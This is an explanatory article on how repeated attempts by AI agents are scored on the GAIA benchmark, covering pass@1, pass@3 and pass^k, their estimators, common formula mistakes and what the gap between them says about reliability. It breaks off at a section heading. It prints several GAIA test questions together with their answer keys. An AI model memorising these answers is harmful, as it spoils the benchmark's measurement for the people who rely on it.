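# Pass@1 and pass@3 on the GAIA benchmark: how repeated attempts are scored and what they show about agent reliability

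## What GAIA asks and how an answer is marked

GAIA is a benchmark for AI agents, a fixed set of 466 test questions, each with one short answer that a program can check. An agent is a language model together with the program that gives it tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and runs it in a loop until it produces an answer. The same agent can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, even when nothing has changed, so its score depends on how attempts are counted. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the questions, and pass@3 is the chance that at least one of three attempts does.

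Researchers at Meta, Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models and datasets) and AutoGPT (an early open-source agent project) released GAIA in November 2023. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, wanted questions that a non-expert understands at once but can only answer by working through a series of steps, usually by finding facts in several places and combining them. Other benchmark designers at the time mostly looked for tasks that people find hard, such as law exams and graduate science. *GAIA* compares its questions to proof of work in cryptography, where a result is hard to produce but easy to verify. No single step is difficult, but a mistake at almost any step makes the answer wrong, so the benchmark is a reasonable way to study reliability as well as ability.

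### Levels and question sets

The questions fall into three levels. One Level 1 question asks how many people actually enrolled in a clinical trial on *H. pylori* in acne patients from January to May 2018, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. The answer is 90. A Level 2 question includes a photograph of a pint of ice cream and asks what percentage its butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, as reported by Wikipedia in 2020. The answer is +4.6.

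The Level 3 sample question starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, which shows two astronauts, one much smaller in the frame. The agent has to identify the smaller one and find his astronaut group. It then has to work out which member of that group had spent the least time in space as of August 2023, excluding those who never flew, and give that person's surname and total minutes in space. The answer is "White; 5876".

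Mialon and colleagues assigned levels by the number of steps and tools that the human annotators used:

- Level 1 generally needs no tool, or one tool and at most five steps.
- Level 2 needs roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools.
- Level 3 has no limit on either.

These definitions are loose. The clinical trial question is Level 1, even though its annotator recorded eight steps. The levels also describe how much work a person did, and an agent may take different steps.

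| Question set | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 146 | 245 | 75 | 466 |
| Validation set (answers public) | 53 | 86 | 26 | 165 |
| Test set (answers withheld) | 93 | 159 | 49 | 301 |
| Text-only subset of the validation set | 39 | 52 | 12 | 103 |

The 2023 GAIA paper gives the split as 166 validation questions and 300 test questions, but the data contain 165 and 301. Anyone can mark an agent on the validation set because its answers are public. A Hugging Face user reported that answers had turned up in Bing's search snippets. For the test set, developers submit their agents' answers to a leaderboard that holds the answer key.

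The text-only subset has 103 of the 165 validation questions and leaves out those that need an image, a recording or another file. *ReThinker* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is one of the papers that use it. Its mix of questions is slightly easier, with 12% at Level 3 compared with 16% in the full validation set, so scores on the two sets are not directly comparable. The subset has only 12 Level 3 questions, so each is worth more than eight percentage points of the score at that level.

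### How people checked the questions, and what they scored

The GAIA team wrote the first questions, then paid annotators from Surge AI, a data-labelling company, to write more. The annotators had to base each question on a reliable source. The answer had to be a number or a few words, stay the same over time and not appear online in plain text. Two other annotators then answered each question independently.

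Of the 623 questions that went through this check, 68% were sound as written, but the share fell from 75% at Level 1 to 47% at Level 3. The team repaired or removed the rest. Since 68% of 623 is about 424, some forty or more of the final 466 questions were presumably repaired. Mialon and colleagues estimate that each question took about two hours of annotator time in total.

The well-known human score of 92% comes from the same exercise. It is the share of correct answers that the two checkers gave on valid questions, and a question counted as valid only if at least one checker agreed with its author. The score is somewhat flattering because a question that both checkers got wrong could not lower it. Since at most one of the two checkers could be wrong on a valid question, the score also implies that one checker was wrong on about 16% of them, so people's results on the same question vary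 too. On Levels 1, 2 and 3, the checkers scored 94%, 92% and 87%, and took about 7, 10 and 18 minutes per question.

The best AI system in the 2023 paper, GPT-4 with plugins, scored 15% overall, with 30% at Level 1, 10% at Level 2 and 0% at Level 3. The researchers helped it by picking the plugins by hand for each question. GPT-4 without plugins, averaged over three runs, scored 9% at Level 1 and under 3% at Level 2.

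Those numbers are now out of date. In June 2026 an agent from the software company CustomGPT.ai reached 93.36% on the test set. The vendor's own account, *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), gives this as 281 of 301 questions correct: 91 of 93 at Level 1, 146 of 159 at Level 2 and 44 of 49 at Level 3. Walker, in *GAIA (General AI Assistants)*, copied the leaderboard's data on 15 July 2026 and found the same entry on top, with second place one question behind and fifth place, an earlier CustomGPT.ai entry, four behind. The top score is therefore the better of at least two from the same company, which makes it a doubtful estimate of pass@1. Walker adds that newer entries have appeared since, so 93.36% should be read as the record in mid-July. It is above the human 92%, but the two numbers come from different questions and different procedures, so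 the comparison is loose.

### From an answer to a mark

To be marked correctly, an agent's answer must be in a particular form. Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* recommends a standard prompt that tells the agent to report its reasoning and then finish with "FINAL ANSWER" followed by its answer. The answer should be a number, as few words as possible, or a comma-separated list. Unless the question specifies otherwise, numbers should have no thousands commas or units, and text should have no articles or abbreviations.

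The final answer then goes to a short marking program, which Hugging Face publishes. It first inspects the key (the stored correct answer) and picks one of three procedures:

- If the key is a number, the program deletes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the agent's answer, converts what is left to a number and tests whether the two are equal. "$89,706.00" matches a key of 89706. "90 participants" does not convert to a number, so it fails against a key of 90. There is no tolerance for rounding, and 4.5 is as wrong as 45 when the key is 4.6.
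- If the key contains a comma or a semicolon, the program treats it as a list. It splits both the key and the answer at every comma and semicolon. If the number of parts differs, the answer fails. Otherwise the program compares the parts in order, numbers as numbers and text as text, ignoring spaces and capitals but not punctuation.
- Any other key is plain text. The program removes spaces and punctuation from both sides, puts everything in lower case and tests whether the results are identical. "Sea gull" matches "seagull", but "St. Petersburg" fails against "Saint Petersburg".

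Mialon and colleagues call this "quasi exact match". Each answer passes or fails, and the score is the percentage that pass. There is no partial credit, so an agent that finds the right astronaut but miscounts the minutes fails the question.

That same astronaut question can also fail an agent that gets everything right. Its wording includes an instruction to use commas as thousands separators in the number of minutes. An agent that obeys will write "White; 5,876". The program splits this at the semicolon and again at the comma, which yields three parts: "White", "5" and "876". The key, as printed in the 2023 paper, yields two. The counts differ and the answer fails, while an agent that ignores the instruction and writes "White; 5876" passes. (Had the key been a single number, the comma would have done no harm, because the program strips commas in that case.)

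This can make an agent look inconsistent across repeated attempts when only its punctuation varied. If an agent reaches the correct finding three times but writes the comma in one of its answers, it gets two passes and a fail. It is unclear how many of the 466 questions allow this.

Some researchers avoid the problem by having a second language model judge whether an answer means the same as the answer key. Tang and colleagues use GPT-4.1 as the judge for GAIA. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) combines answer matching with a semantic check on the 165 validation questions.

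A model judge used only after a failed match can only turn fails into passes, so its score is at least as high as the official program's on the same answers. A model judge that does all the marking can err in both directions, and its verdict on a borderline answer might change from one call to the next. Mialon and colleagues chose short factual answers partly to avoid relying on a model for marking. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a study of a commercial agent, also uses exact match, with no partial credit. Because marking methods differ, two studies of the same agent on the same questions could publish different scores even if the agent gave the same answers.

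### What a mark leaves out

The scoring program checks only the final answer. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, explaining that many routes can lead to a correct answer and that they saw no simple way to grade them. An answer recalled from memory therefore scores the same as one found through research. GPT-4 without web access solved some questions that the annotators had browsed the web to answer, mostly because it had memorised the facts it needed to combine.

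Agents often make errors while working towards an answer. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) draws on 117 trajectories (full records of an attempt, with its reasoning and tool calls) from an agent that Hugging Face built and ran on GAIA questions. Experts had marked 570 errors in them, nearly five per attempt, and rated 270 as high-impact. The count does not separate attempts that ended in right answers from those that ended in wrong ones, so it does not show how often an agent reached a right answer through faulty work.

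*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) measured how often reasoning that ends in a correct answer contains an error, though not on GAIA. It found a genuine error in 24 of 154 such traces, or about 16%. That figure is uncertain because the two arms of the review agreed on whether a trace contained an error only 79% of the time, and the authors had to settle the label themselves in 16 of the 24 cases. Mialon and colleagues argue that bad reasoning is less likely to produce an exact free-form answer than the right option on a multiple-choice test. That seems plausible, but apparently no one has measured the rate on GAIA.

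The answer key can also be wrong. Users have opened at least five threads on the dataset's Hugging Face discussion page whose titles dispute answers in the validation set. These complaints are unconfirmed, and no published audit appears to count the errors in GAIA's key. The leaderboard gives a rough bound for the test set. If one agent matched 281 of the 301 answers in the key, then at most 20 of them (under 7%) can be wrong in a way that fails every correct answer, unless the agent repeated some of the annotators' mistakes. An error of this kind fails a correct answer on every attempt, so it lowers both pass@1 and pass@3.

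A web page that held the evidence in 2023 may have moved, changed or begun to block automated visitors. The GAIA team tried to limit this by preferring stable sources, specifying dates or page versions and checking that websites allowed automated access, but still expected the benchmark to decay.

The closest measurement comes from a different benchmark, AssistantBench, which also matches answers to questions about the open web. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) re-examined 23 failed attempts on it and attributed five to broken tasks. The causes included dead search engines and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. Twenty-three cases are too few to estimate a rate for GAIA, but GAIA agents use the same web. A CAPTCHA may also stop one attempt and not the next, which makes the agent look inconsistent when the website caused the difference.

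Mialon and colleagues suggested removing broken questions and adding new ones every year. In June 2026 the test set still had 93, 159 and 49 questions at the three levels, which are exactly the 2023 totals minus the validation set, so few questions have probably been replaced.

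## Three ways to score repeated attempts: pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent answers a given question correctly with probability p each time it tries, and that its attempts are independent, so one result does not change the odds of the next. Three scores for that question follow:

- Pass@1 is simply p.
- Pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is whatever remains.
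- Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is p^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

A benchmark's score is the average of these values over its questions. With k = 1 all three agree, but by k = 3 they are already far apart for most values of p:

| Pass@1 (p) | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| 95% | 99.99% | 85.7% |

Which score matters depends on how people will use the agent. Pass@1 suits someone who asks once and acts on the answer. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) says that pass@k shows whether an agent can complete a task by retrying after a failure, and pass^k shows whether it succeeds consistently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents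 whose users expect the same quality every time.

Brooker (2026), in a blog post, calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving" because a fairly low k makes almost anything look good. A six-sided die has a 17% chance of showing a six on one roll, but an 84% chance of showing at least one six in ten rolls. Brooker argues that people are much less forgiving, and that a user whose agent worked once in ten tries will call it junk. He still accepts pass@k where tasks are simple, evaluators are reliable and no human is in the loop. Pass@k originated with short programming problems, which come close to meeting those conditions.

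### Where pass@k and pass^k come from

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs, on 164 programming problems with unit tests, which run a program and check its output. They used the pass@k metric from Kulal and colleagues (2019) and added a better way to estimate it. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems when it wrote one program for each. When it wrote 100 programs for each problem, at least one passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems.

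A programmer who has the unit tests can achieve the higher score by running them on all 100 programs and keeping one that passes. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the unit tests pick the best of k samples. Without the tests, the programmer needs another way to choose. When Chen and colleagues chose the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token (a token is a word or piece of a word), the score was 44.5%, much closer to the single-attempt result.

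On GAIA, the oracle is the answer key. A user with a new question has no key, so three attempts may give them three different answers and no sure way to tell which is right. Running the agent three times therefore doesn't by itself give a user the success rate that GAIA pass@3 reports.

Chen and colleagues also found that the best temperature (a setting that controls how much the output varies) depends on the score being measured. For one of their models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A more varied set of samples is more likely to include at least one that works, even if the typical sample is worse. A pass@1 and a pass@3 measured at different temperatures therefore describe differently configured agents.

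Three years later, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service agents. In this benchmark, an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools to change shop orders or flight bookings while following the company's rules. A program then checks whether the database ended up in the correct state and whether the agent gave the customer the required information. The simulated customer words the same request differently each time, so repeated attempts resemble several customers with the same problem. A company needs the agent to serve all of them correctly, because success with one customer doesn't help another who got the wrong refund.

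With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the agent completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt. Its pass^8 was only about 25%.

### Estimating the scores from a limited number of attempts

Researchers don't know p for a real question, so they must estimate it from n attempts, of which c succeeded. The obvious estimate of pass@1 is c/n. The standard method for estimating the other two scores is to count groups of attempts.

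Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, and let it be zero when k is larger than n. There are C(n, k) possible groups of k attempts. Since n − c attempts failed, C(n − c, k) of the groups contain only failures, and C(c, k) contain only successes. This gives:

- estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Both estimators are unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the whole experiment they average out to the true value. For pass@k, any group of k different attempts consists of independent attempts at the question, so the chance that at least one succeeded is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is true of every group, so the average over all groups has the same expected value. Overlap between the groups affects only how noisy the estimate is. The argument for pass^k is the same, with p^k in place of 1 − (1 − p)^k.

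If an agent makes five attempts at a question and succeeds on the first two, then n = 5 and c = 2. For k = 3, there are C(5, 3) = 10 possible groups of three attempts. Only the group made up of the third, fourth and fifth attempts contains no success, so estimated pass@3 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. The agent succeeded only twice, so no group contains three successes and estimated pass^3 is 0. Estimated pass@1 is 2/5 = 0.4.

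Three successes in a row may still be possible when the estimate is 0. If p is 0.4, the true pass^3 is 0.064, but the estimator returns 0 whenever two or fewer of the five attempts succeed. It gives too high a value in the remaining cases, and these errors cancel on average. Similarly, an agent with no successes on a question may still be able to solve it. With p = 0.1, an agent will fail all three of its attempts 73% of the time.

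When there are exactly three attempts and k = 3, there is only one group. Estimated pass@3 is then 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, while estimated pass^3 is 1 only if all three did. Two GAIA papers define their scores in this way: *Agent KB* (2025) counts a question towards pass@3 if any of three independently generated solutions is correct, and *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025) has the same definition for N executions. An invented example with five questions shows the calculation:

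| Question | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Any correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | yes | yes |
| B | pass | fail | pass | yes | no |
| C | fail | pass | fail | yes | no |
| D | pass | fail | fail | yes | no |
| E | fail | fail | fail | no | no |

Pass@3 is 4/5, or 80%, and pass^3 is 1/5, or 20%. Seven of the 15 attempts succeeded, so pass@1 is 47%.

Three attempts are the minimum for k = 3, but scoring only k attempts can give a noisy result. Chen and colleagues therefore generated 200 programs per problem for values of k up to 100.

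The counting formulas need at least k attempts per question. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) estimate the scores from fewer attempts by fitting a statistical distribution to the success probabilities of all the questions and extrapolating from it. In tests on mathematics and science questions with ten attempts each, their estimates of pass^60 were off by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for raising each question's success rate to the 60th power. They still recommend the counting formulas whenever there are at least k attempts. Pass@3 on GAIA needs only three runs, so there is little reason to extrapolate.

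### Mistakes with the formulas

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^3 applies to a single question, so using the benchmark-wide pass@1 as p can give a badly wrong result. If an agent always solves half the questions in a benchmark and never solves the other half, its pass@1 and pass@3 are both 50%, because retries change nothing. The formula with p = 0.5 gives 87.5%.

Real agents show the same problem. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on 500 software repair tasks. One agent had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, all computed task by task. Putting 34.4% into the formulas would have given a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. Using the average overstates pass@k and understates pass^k unless every question has the same p, and the error grows as p varies more between questions.

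An example in Anthropic's guide invites this mistake. The guide says that an agent with a 75% success rate per trial has a 42% chance of passing three trials, since 0.75 cubed is about 0.42. That is correct for one task, but if 75% is the average over a set of tasks, pass^3 could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. It would be 56%, for example, if the agent always solved half of the tasks and solved the rest half the time. The guide notes that each task has its own success rate, but also says that by k = 10 pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k falls to 0%. Neither would happen on a benchmark with many questions that the agent always solves and many that it never solves.

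For a whole benchmark, 42% is the chance that the agent succeeds on three tasks drawn independently at random, with one attempt at each. A business may well want to know that chance, but it is not pass^3.

Schmid (2025), in *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, gives the formula for pass^k as (c/n)^k, the observed success rate raised to the power k. This treats the observed rate as if it were the true success rate p, and the result is too high on average. Milletarì and Kundu explain that the formula is equivalent to drawing k attempts with replacement, so the same attempt can count more than once. An agent that succeeds once in three attempts gets a pass^3 of (1/3)^3, or 3.7%, because its one success can be drawn three times.

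The error shrinks as n grows. In Schmid's example, with 70 successes in 100 attempts, the two methods nearly agree: the formula gives 34.3% and the counting method 33.9%. Agent evaluations usually have far fewer attempts. If p is 0.4, the true pass^3 is 6.4%, but (c/n)^3 averages 12.4% with five attempts. With three attempts, a common number for GAIA, it averages 16.5%, about 2.6 times the true value.

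Chen and colleagues show in an appendix that the matching shortcut for pass@k, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, is too low on average. For the same agent with five attempts, it averages 70.0%, while the true pass@3 is 78.4%. The shortcut understates pass@k when applied to one question's observed success rate, but tends to overstate it when applied to the average over a varied benchmark. The two errors can partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to be equal.

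**Counting unit tests as attempts.** In the counting formulas, n is the number of independent attempts at the same task. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations that instead set n to the number of unit tests for a single program and c to the number that passed. A program that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a "pass@5" of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000. Both programs failed, since a correct program must pass every test, and the second scores higher only because it had fewer tests.

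In their simulated benchmark of ten tasks and three agents, with eight attempts per task, this method gave scores of 0.96 to 0.98, while the correct calculation gave 0.00 to 0.13. Jiang and colleagues say the mistake is current practice, but they demonstrate it in their own evaluation framework, so it is unclear how common it is elsewhere. Their name for the corrected score, "reliability@k", is a poor choice because the score is ordinary pass@k, which can be high for an agent that succeeds on only one attempt in five.

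GAIA gives no partial credit, so this exact mistake is not possible there, but a similar one is. A scaffold may run several searches or draft several answers before it submits one, and all of that counts as a single attempt. If the agent learns that its first answer was wrong and tries again, the second try is not independent of the first, so the formulas above do not apply.

### Average of runs, best run and majority vote

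Researchers who run an agent several times often publish other summaries, sometimes with "pass" in the name. One is the plain average of the run scores, which is the standard estimate of pass@1. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that the counting formula reduces to this average when k = 1. In the invented example above, the run scores of 60%, 40% and 40% average to the same 47%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which introduced a Chinese reasoning model, likewise calculates pass@1 as the average correctness of several responses. Other papers call this number avg@3 or avg@8, where the 3 or 8 is the number of runs averaged, not the number of chances the agent had at each question.

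The best run is the highest score among several complete runs, 60% in the invented example. A majority vote, labeled maj@k or cons@k, submits the most frequent answer among several attempts. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) reports all of these for GAIA. It tests two versions of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, eight times each. The first version was trained on example trajectories, and the second had the same training followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The reported percentages are consistent with the 103-question text-only subset.

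| Score over eight runs | Trained on examples | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of runs (pass@1) | 41.6% | 42.8% |
| Best run | 47.6% | 45.6% |
| Worst run | 36.9% | 39.8% |
| Majority vote | 46.6% | 44.7% |
| Pass@8 | 71.8% | 68.9% |

A table could therefore accurately report the same agent's score as 42%, 48% or 72%. Putting the 41.6% average into 1 − (1 − p)^8 would have given a fourth figure, 98.6%. The choice of score also changes which version looks better. The version with reinforcement learning scores higher on the average and the worst run, and lower on the other three measures. Chance could explain these differences, but they are about as large as the improvements that many papers report.

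*Don't Lose the Thread* labels the best run's score "Best Pass@1", which is easy to misread. The best run scores above the average because of luck, and its score tends to rise as a developer makes more runs, even if the agent stays the same. It also differs from pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of the k runs solves it, because it includes only the correct answers from a single run. For the same k runs, pass@k is never lower than the best run's score, and pass^k is never higher than the worst run's.

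Majority vote is the only one of these scores that requires the answers themselves, rather than just a record of which attempts were correct. Suppose an agent is right on 40% of its attempts at a question. A vote over many attempts will almost always pick the wrong answer if the other 60% all give the same one, but will usually pick the correct answer if the wrong answers are all different. The agent's pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3 on the question are the same in both cases.

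## What the gap between pass@1 and pass@3 shows about an agent

Suppose two agents both have a pass@1 of 60%. One always solves the same 60% of the questions and never solves the rest. The other has a 60% chance of solving any question each time it tries. Retries do nothing for the agent with fixed results, so its pass@3 is 60%, and so is its pass^3, the chance that all three attempts succeed. The agent with a 60% chance on every question has a pass@3 of 93.6% and a pass^3 of only 21.6%. The table adds a weaker agent, with a 50% chance on every question:

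| Agent | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Gap | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 60% of questions | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 60% |
| Has a 60% chance on every question | 60% | 93.6% | 33.6 points | 21.6% |
| Has a 50% chance on every question | 50% | 87.5% | 37.5 points | 12.5% |

Pass@3 can reverse the ranking that pass@1 gives. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task scores 27.5 points higher on pass@3 than an agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks, even though a user who asks only once would do better with the second agent.

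Real agents fall between these extremes, but two agents with nearly the same pass@1 can still differ in how consistently they solve tasks. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) ran coding agents three times on each of 284 software tasks. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, running in the company's own coding tool, had a pass@1 of 31.6%, and the larger Opus 4.6, running in a minimal scaffold (the program around the model), had 31.8%. Opus 4.6 solved 21.1% of the tasks on all three attempts, while Sonnet 4.6 solved only 14.4%.

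When one agent leads on pass@1 and another leads on pass@k, the reversal may be due to chance. In *Don't Lose the Thread*, the version of the agent with reinforcement learning led on pass@1 by 1.2 points, and the version without it led on pass@8 by three questions out of 103, all at Level 2. The standard deviations of single-run scores were larger than the pass@1 lead, at 1.9 points with reinforcement learning and 3.5 without. Another eight runs might well reverse either result.

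Reversals may also be fairly uncommon. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in a game engine, ranked models by pass@1 and by the chance that all five attempts succeed. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. This supports using pass@1 to judge which agent is more consistent, but the comparison didn't include rankings by pass@3.

### Where the gap comes from

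Take a question that the agent solves with probability p on each independent attempt. Pass@3 gains on pass@1 when one attempt fails but at least one of two further attempts succeeds. The single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. At least one of the other two succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which equals p(2 − p). Multiplying the two gives the gap for that question:

pass@3 − pass@1 = p(1 − p)(2 − p)

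The gap for a whole benchmark is the average of this expression over its questions. Questions the agent always solves (p = 1) or never solves (p = 0) add nothing, so the gap comes entirely from questions it solves only sometimes. The expression is largest at p ≈ 42%, where it reaches 38.5 points, so no agent can have a larger true gap on any benchmark.

With two attempts instead of three, the result is simpler:

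pass@2 − pass@1 = 1 − (1 − p)² − p = p(1 − p)

If an agent solves a question with probability p, the variance of a single result, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, is p(1 − p). The average of this variance over the questions is the within-question variance, which measures how much results differ between attempts at the same question. The gap between pass@1 and pass@3 is the same average, but with each question's variance multiplied by 2 − p. The variance of a question that the agent almost never solves therefore gets nearly twice the weight of the variance of one that it almost always solves.

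Pass^3 falls below pass@1 for the same reason that pass@3 rises above it, but with different weights:

pass@1 − pass^3 = p − p³ = p(1 − p)(1 + p)

Questions that the agent usually solves get more weight here, because an agent with a 90% chance of solving a question gains little from a retry and loses more if it must succeed three times.

Because of these weights, the gap means little without pass@1. An agent with a 10% chance of answering each question correctly has a gap of about 17 points, and so does an agent with an 82% chance. But the weaker agent's pass^3, the chance that all three attempts are correct, is 0.1%, while the stronger agent's is 55%.

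### How closely the two scores determine pass^3

Someone who reads a paper with only pass@1 and pass@3 in it can still work out limits for pass^3. Suppose the researchers ran the agent three times. Let s0, s1, s2 and s3 be the shares of questions with zero, one, two and three successes. Then:

- pass@1 = (s1 + 2·s2 + 3·s3) / 3
- pass@3 = s1 + s2 + s3
- pass^3 = s3

Subtracting pass@1 from pass@3 gives the gap, G:

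G = (2·s1 + s2) / 3

The drop from pass@1 to pass^3 is (s1 + 2·s2) / 3. It contains the same two shares with the weights swapped. If every question with mixed results has exactly one success, then s2 is zero and the drop is half of G. If every such question has exactly two successes, then s1 is zero and the drop is twice G. All other cases lie in between, so:

pass@1 − 2G ≤ pass^3 ≤ pass@1 − G/2

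If the lower limit is negative, it is set to zero. In the invented five-question example from the previous section, pass@1 was 47% and pass@3 was 80%. The limits on pass^3 are therefore 0% and 30%, and its actual value was 20%.

The limits are exact only if pass@1 is the average of the same three runs that produced pass@3, because a pass@1 from a different run adds its own random variation.

*Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) reports both scores for Reagent-U, an agent built on the small open model Qwen3-8B. Fan, Feng and colleagues trained the agent with reinforcement learning, using a second model to score and criticise its reasoning. On GAIA's 165 validation questions, Reagent-U had a pass@1 of 38.8% (64 questions) and a pass@3 of 53.9% (89 questions), a gap of 25 questions, or 15.2 points.

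If the 38.8% is an average over the same three runs, pass^3 could be anywhere from about 9% to 31%. At the low end, Reagent-U would have solved 14 questions every time and another 75 exactly twice. At the high end, it would have solved 51 questions every time, one twice and 37 once. The second pattern would make it a more useful agent because it would solve more questions dependably, but both patterns produce exactly the published scores, so those scores can't show which one occurred.

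That condition probably doesn't hold, because the pass@1 scores seem to come from single runs. Fan and colleagues do not describe pass@1 as an average, and all six pass@1 values in their comparison correspond to whole numbers of questions. A single run always gives a whole number, but an average of three runs would do so about a third of the time. The lower limit equals three times pass@1 minus twice pass@3, so if luck moves pass@1 by two points, the lower limit moves by six. The upper limit moves by three.

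The low end of the range is implausible, however, because independent attempts would be very unlikely to produce 75 questions with exactly two successes and none with exactly one. If each question has a fixed success probability and both published scores are exactly right, the range for pass^3 narrows to about 19% to 30%. An agent would score about 19% if it had no chance on 45% of the questions and a 70% chance on each of the others. It would score about 30% if it always solved 29% of the questions and had a 13% chance on each of the others. The two scores therefore leave Reagent-U's pass^3 uncertain by about 11 points, even before allowing for luck in the runs.

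Reporting pass@2 as well would remove the uncertainty about pass^3. For every value of p, pass@3 − pass^3 equals 3p(1 − p), which is three times the difference between pass@2 and pass@1. A reader could therefore calculate pass^3 exactly from a paper that gave pass@1, pass@2 and pass@3 from the same runs. Publishing pass^3 itself would be easier, since it can be calculated from the three runs used for pass@3.

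The gap also depends on the question set. On the text-only subset, Reagent-U solved 45 of 103 questions at pass@1 and 55 at pass@3, a gap of about 10 points. If those figures come from the same runs as the full results, then 15 of the 25 extra questions solved at pass@3 were among the 62 outside the subset, where the gap would be 24 points. A gap measured on the text-only subset may therefore be a poor estimate of the same agent's gap on the full validation set.

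### Unreliability or untapped ability

Bjarnason and colleagues take a large rise from pass@1 to pass@k as a sign that the agent has the potential to solve many tasks but needs several attempts to find the right path. They take a large drop from pass@1 to pass^k as a sign that the agent's success depends heavily on random choices.

With two attempts, pass@2 is above pass@1 by the average of p(1 − p), and pass^2 is below pass@1 by the same amount. With three attempts the weights differ, but both differences still come from the questions that the agent sometimes solves. A large gap therefore reflects both untapped ability and unreliability, and an agent cannot have much of one without a fair amount of the other.

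Interpreting the gap as unreliability requires fewer assumptions. If an agent solves a question on one attempt and fails it on another, a user who asks once may get the failure. The gap doesn't show what share of the agent's successes a user can count on. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran 87 tasks five times each with an agent based on a Sonnet model. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time, so half of its apparent successes were unreliable.

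The same calculation, pass^5 divided by pass@5, separates agents better than the gap does. DeepSWE-preview, the coding agent in the previous section with a pass@1 of 34.4%, had a gap of 18.5 points between pass@1 and pass@5. Devstral-2, another agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, had a gap of 12.7 points, from 63.5% to 76.2%, and a pass^5 of 49.1%. The gaps differ by only 5.8 points, but the calculation shows that, of the tasks each agent solved at least once in five attempts, DeepSWE-preview solved about 29% all five times and Devstral-2 about 64%.

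The gap between pass@1 and pass@3 shows untapped ability in a limited sense. Milletarì and Kundu describe it as revealing solutions that an agent can produce, but not consistently. If an agent has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, it evidently has the tools and knowledge to reach the answer, and a better way to choose among its attempts might recover it. But they also warn that pass@k neither predicts nor bounds what an agent could achieve after further training, so an agent with a pass@3 of 54% might later score below or above 54% on a single attempt.

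A rare success is also weak evidence of ability. Some GAIA answers are small whole numbers, which an agent can get right by guessing or by using a wrong method. If the chance of this is 5% on each attempt, the chance of at least one lucky answer in three attempts is 14%. Lucky answers inflate the gap more than they inflate pass@1, because the gap gives the most weight to questions with a low p.

The gap between pass@1 and pass@3 can grow even when an agent's ability stays the same. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran agents three times per task and made some of their tool calls fail, imitating timeouts and rate limits. Pass@3 stayed fairly stable, but pass^3, the share of tasks passed in all three runs, fell by up to 24 points. In the worst case, then, roughly a quarter of the tasks went from three passes to one or two. If nothing else changed, pass@1 fell by 8 to 16 points and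 the gap widened by the same amount. It would be odd to call that untapped ability, since the agents could already do those tasks and the tools had become less dependable.

GAIA agents work on the open web, where such failures happen without anyone injecting them, so the websites may cause some of the gap between pass@1 and pass@3. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports generally lower consistency on GAIA than on the customer service tasks of τ-bench, and suggests that the likely reason is that GAIA's tasks are more open-ended.

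A 15-point gap could come from near-misses, unreliable websites or a few lucky guesses. A large gap is therefore a good reason to look at the individual questions, but not a good basis for praising or criticising the agent.

### Why a small gap can mislead

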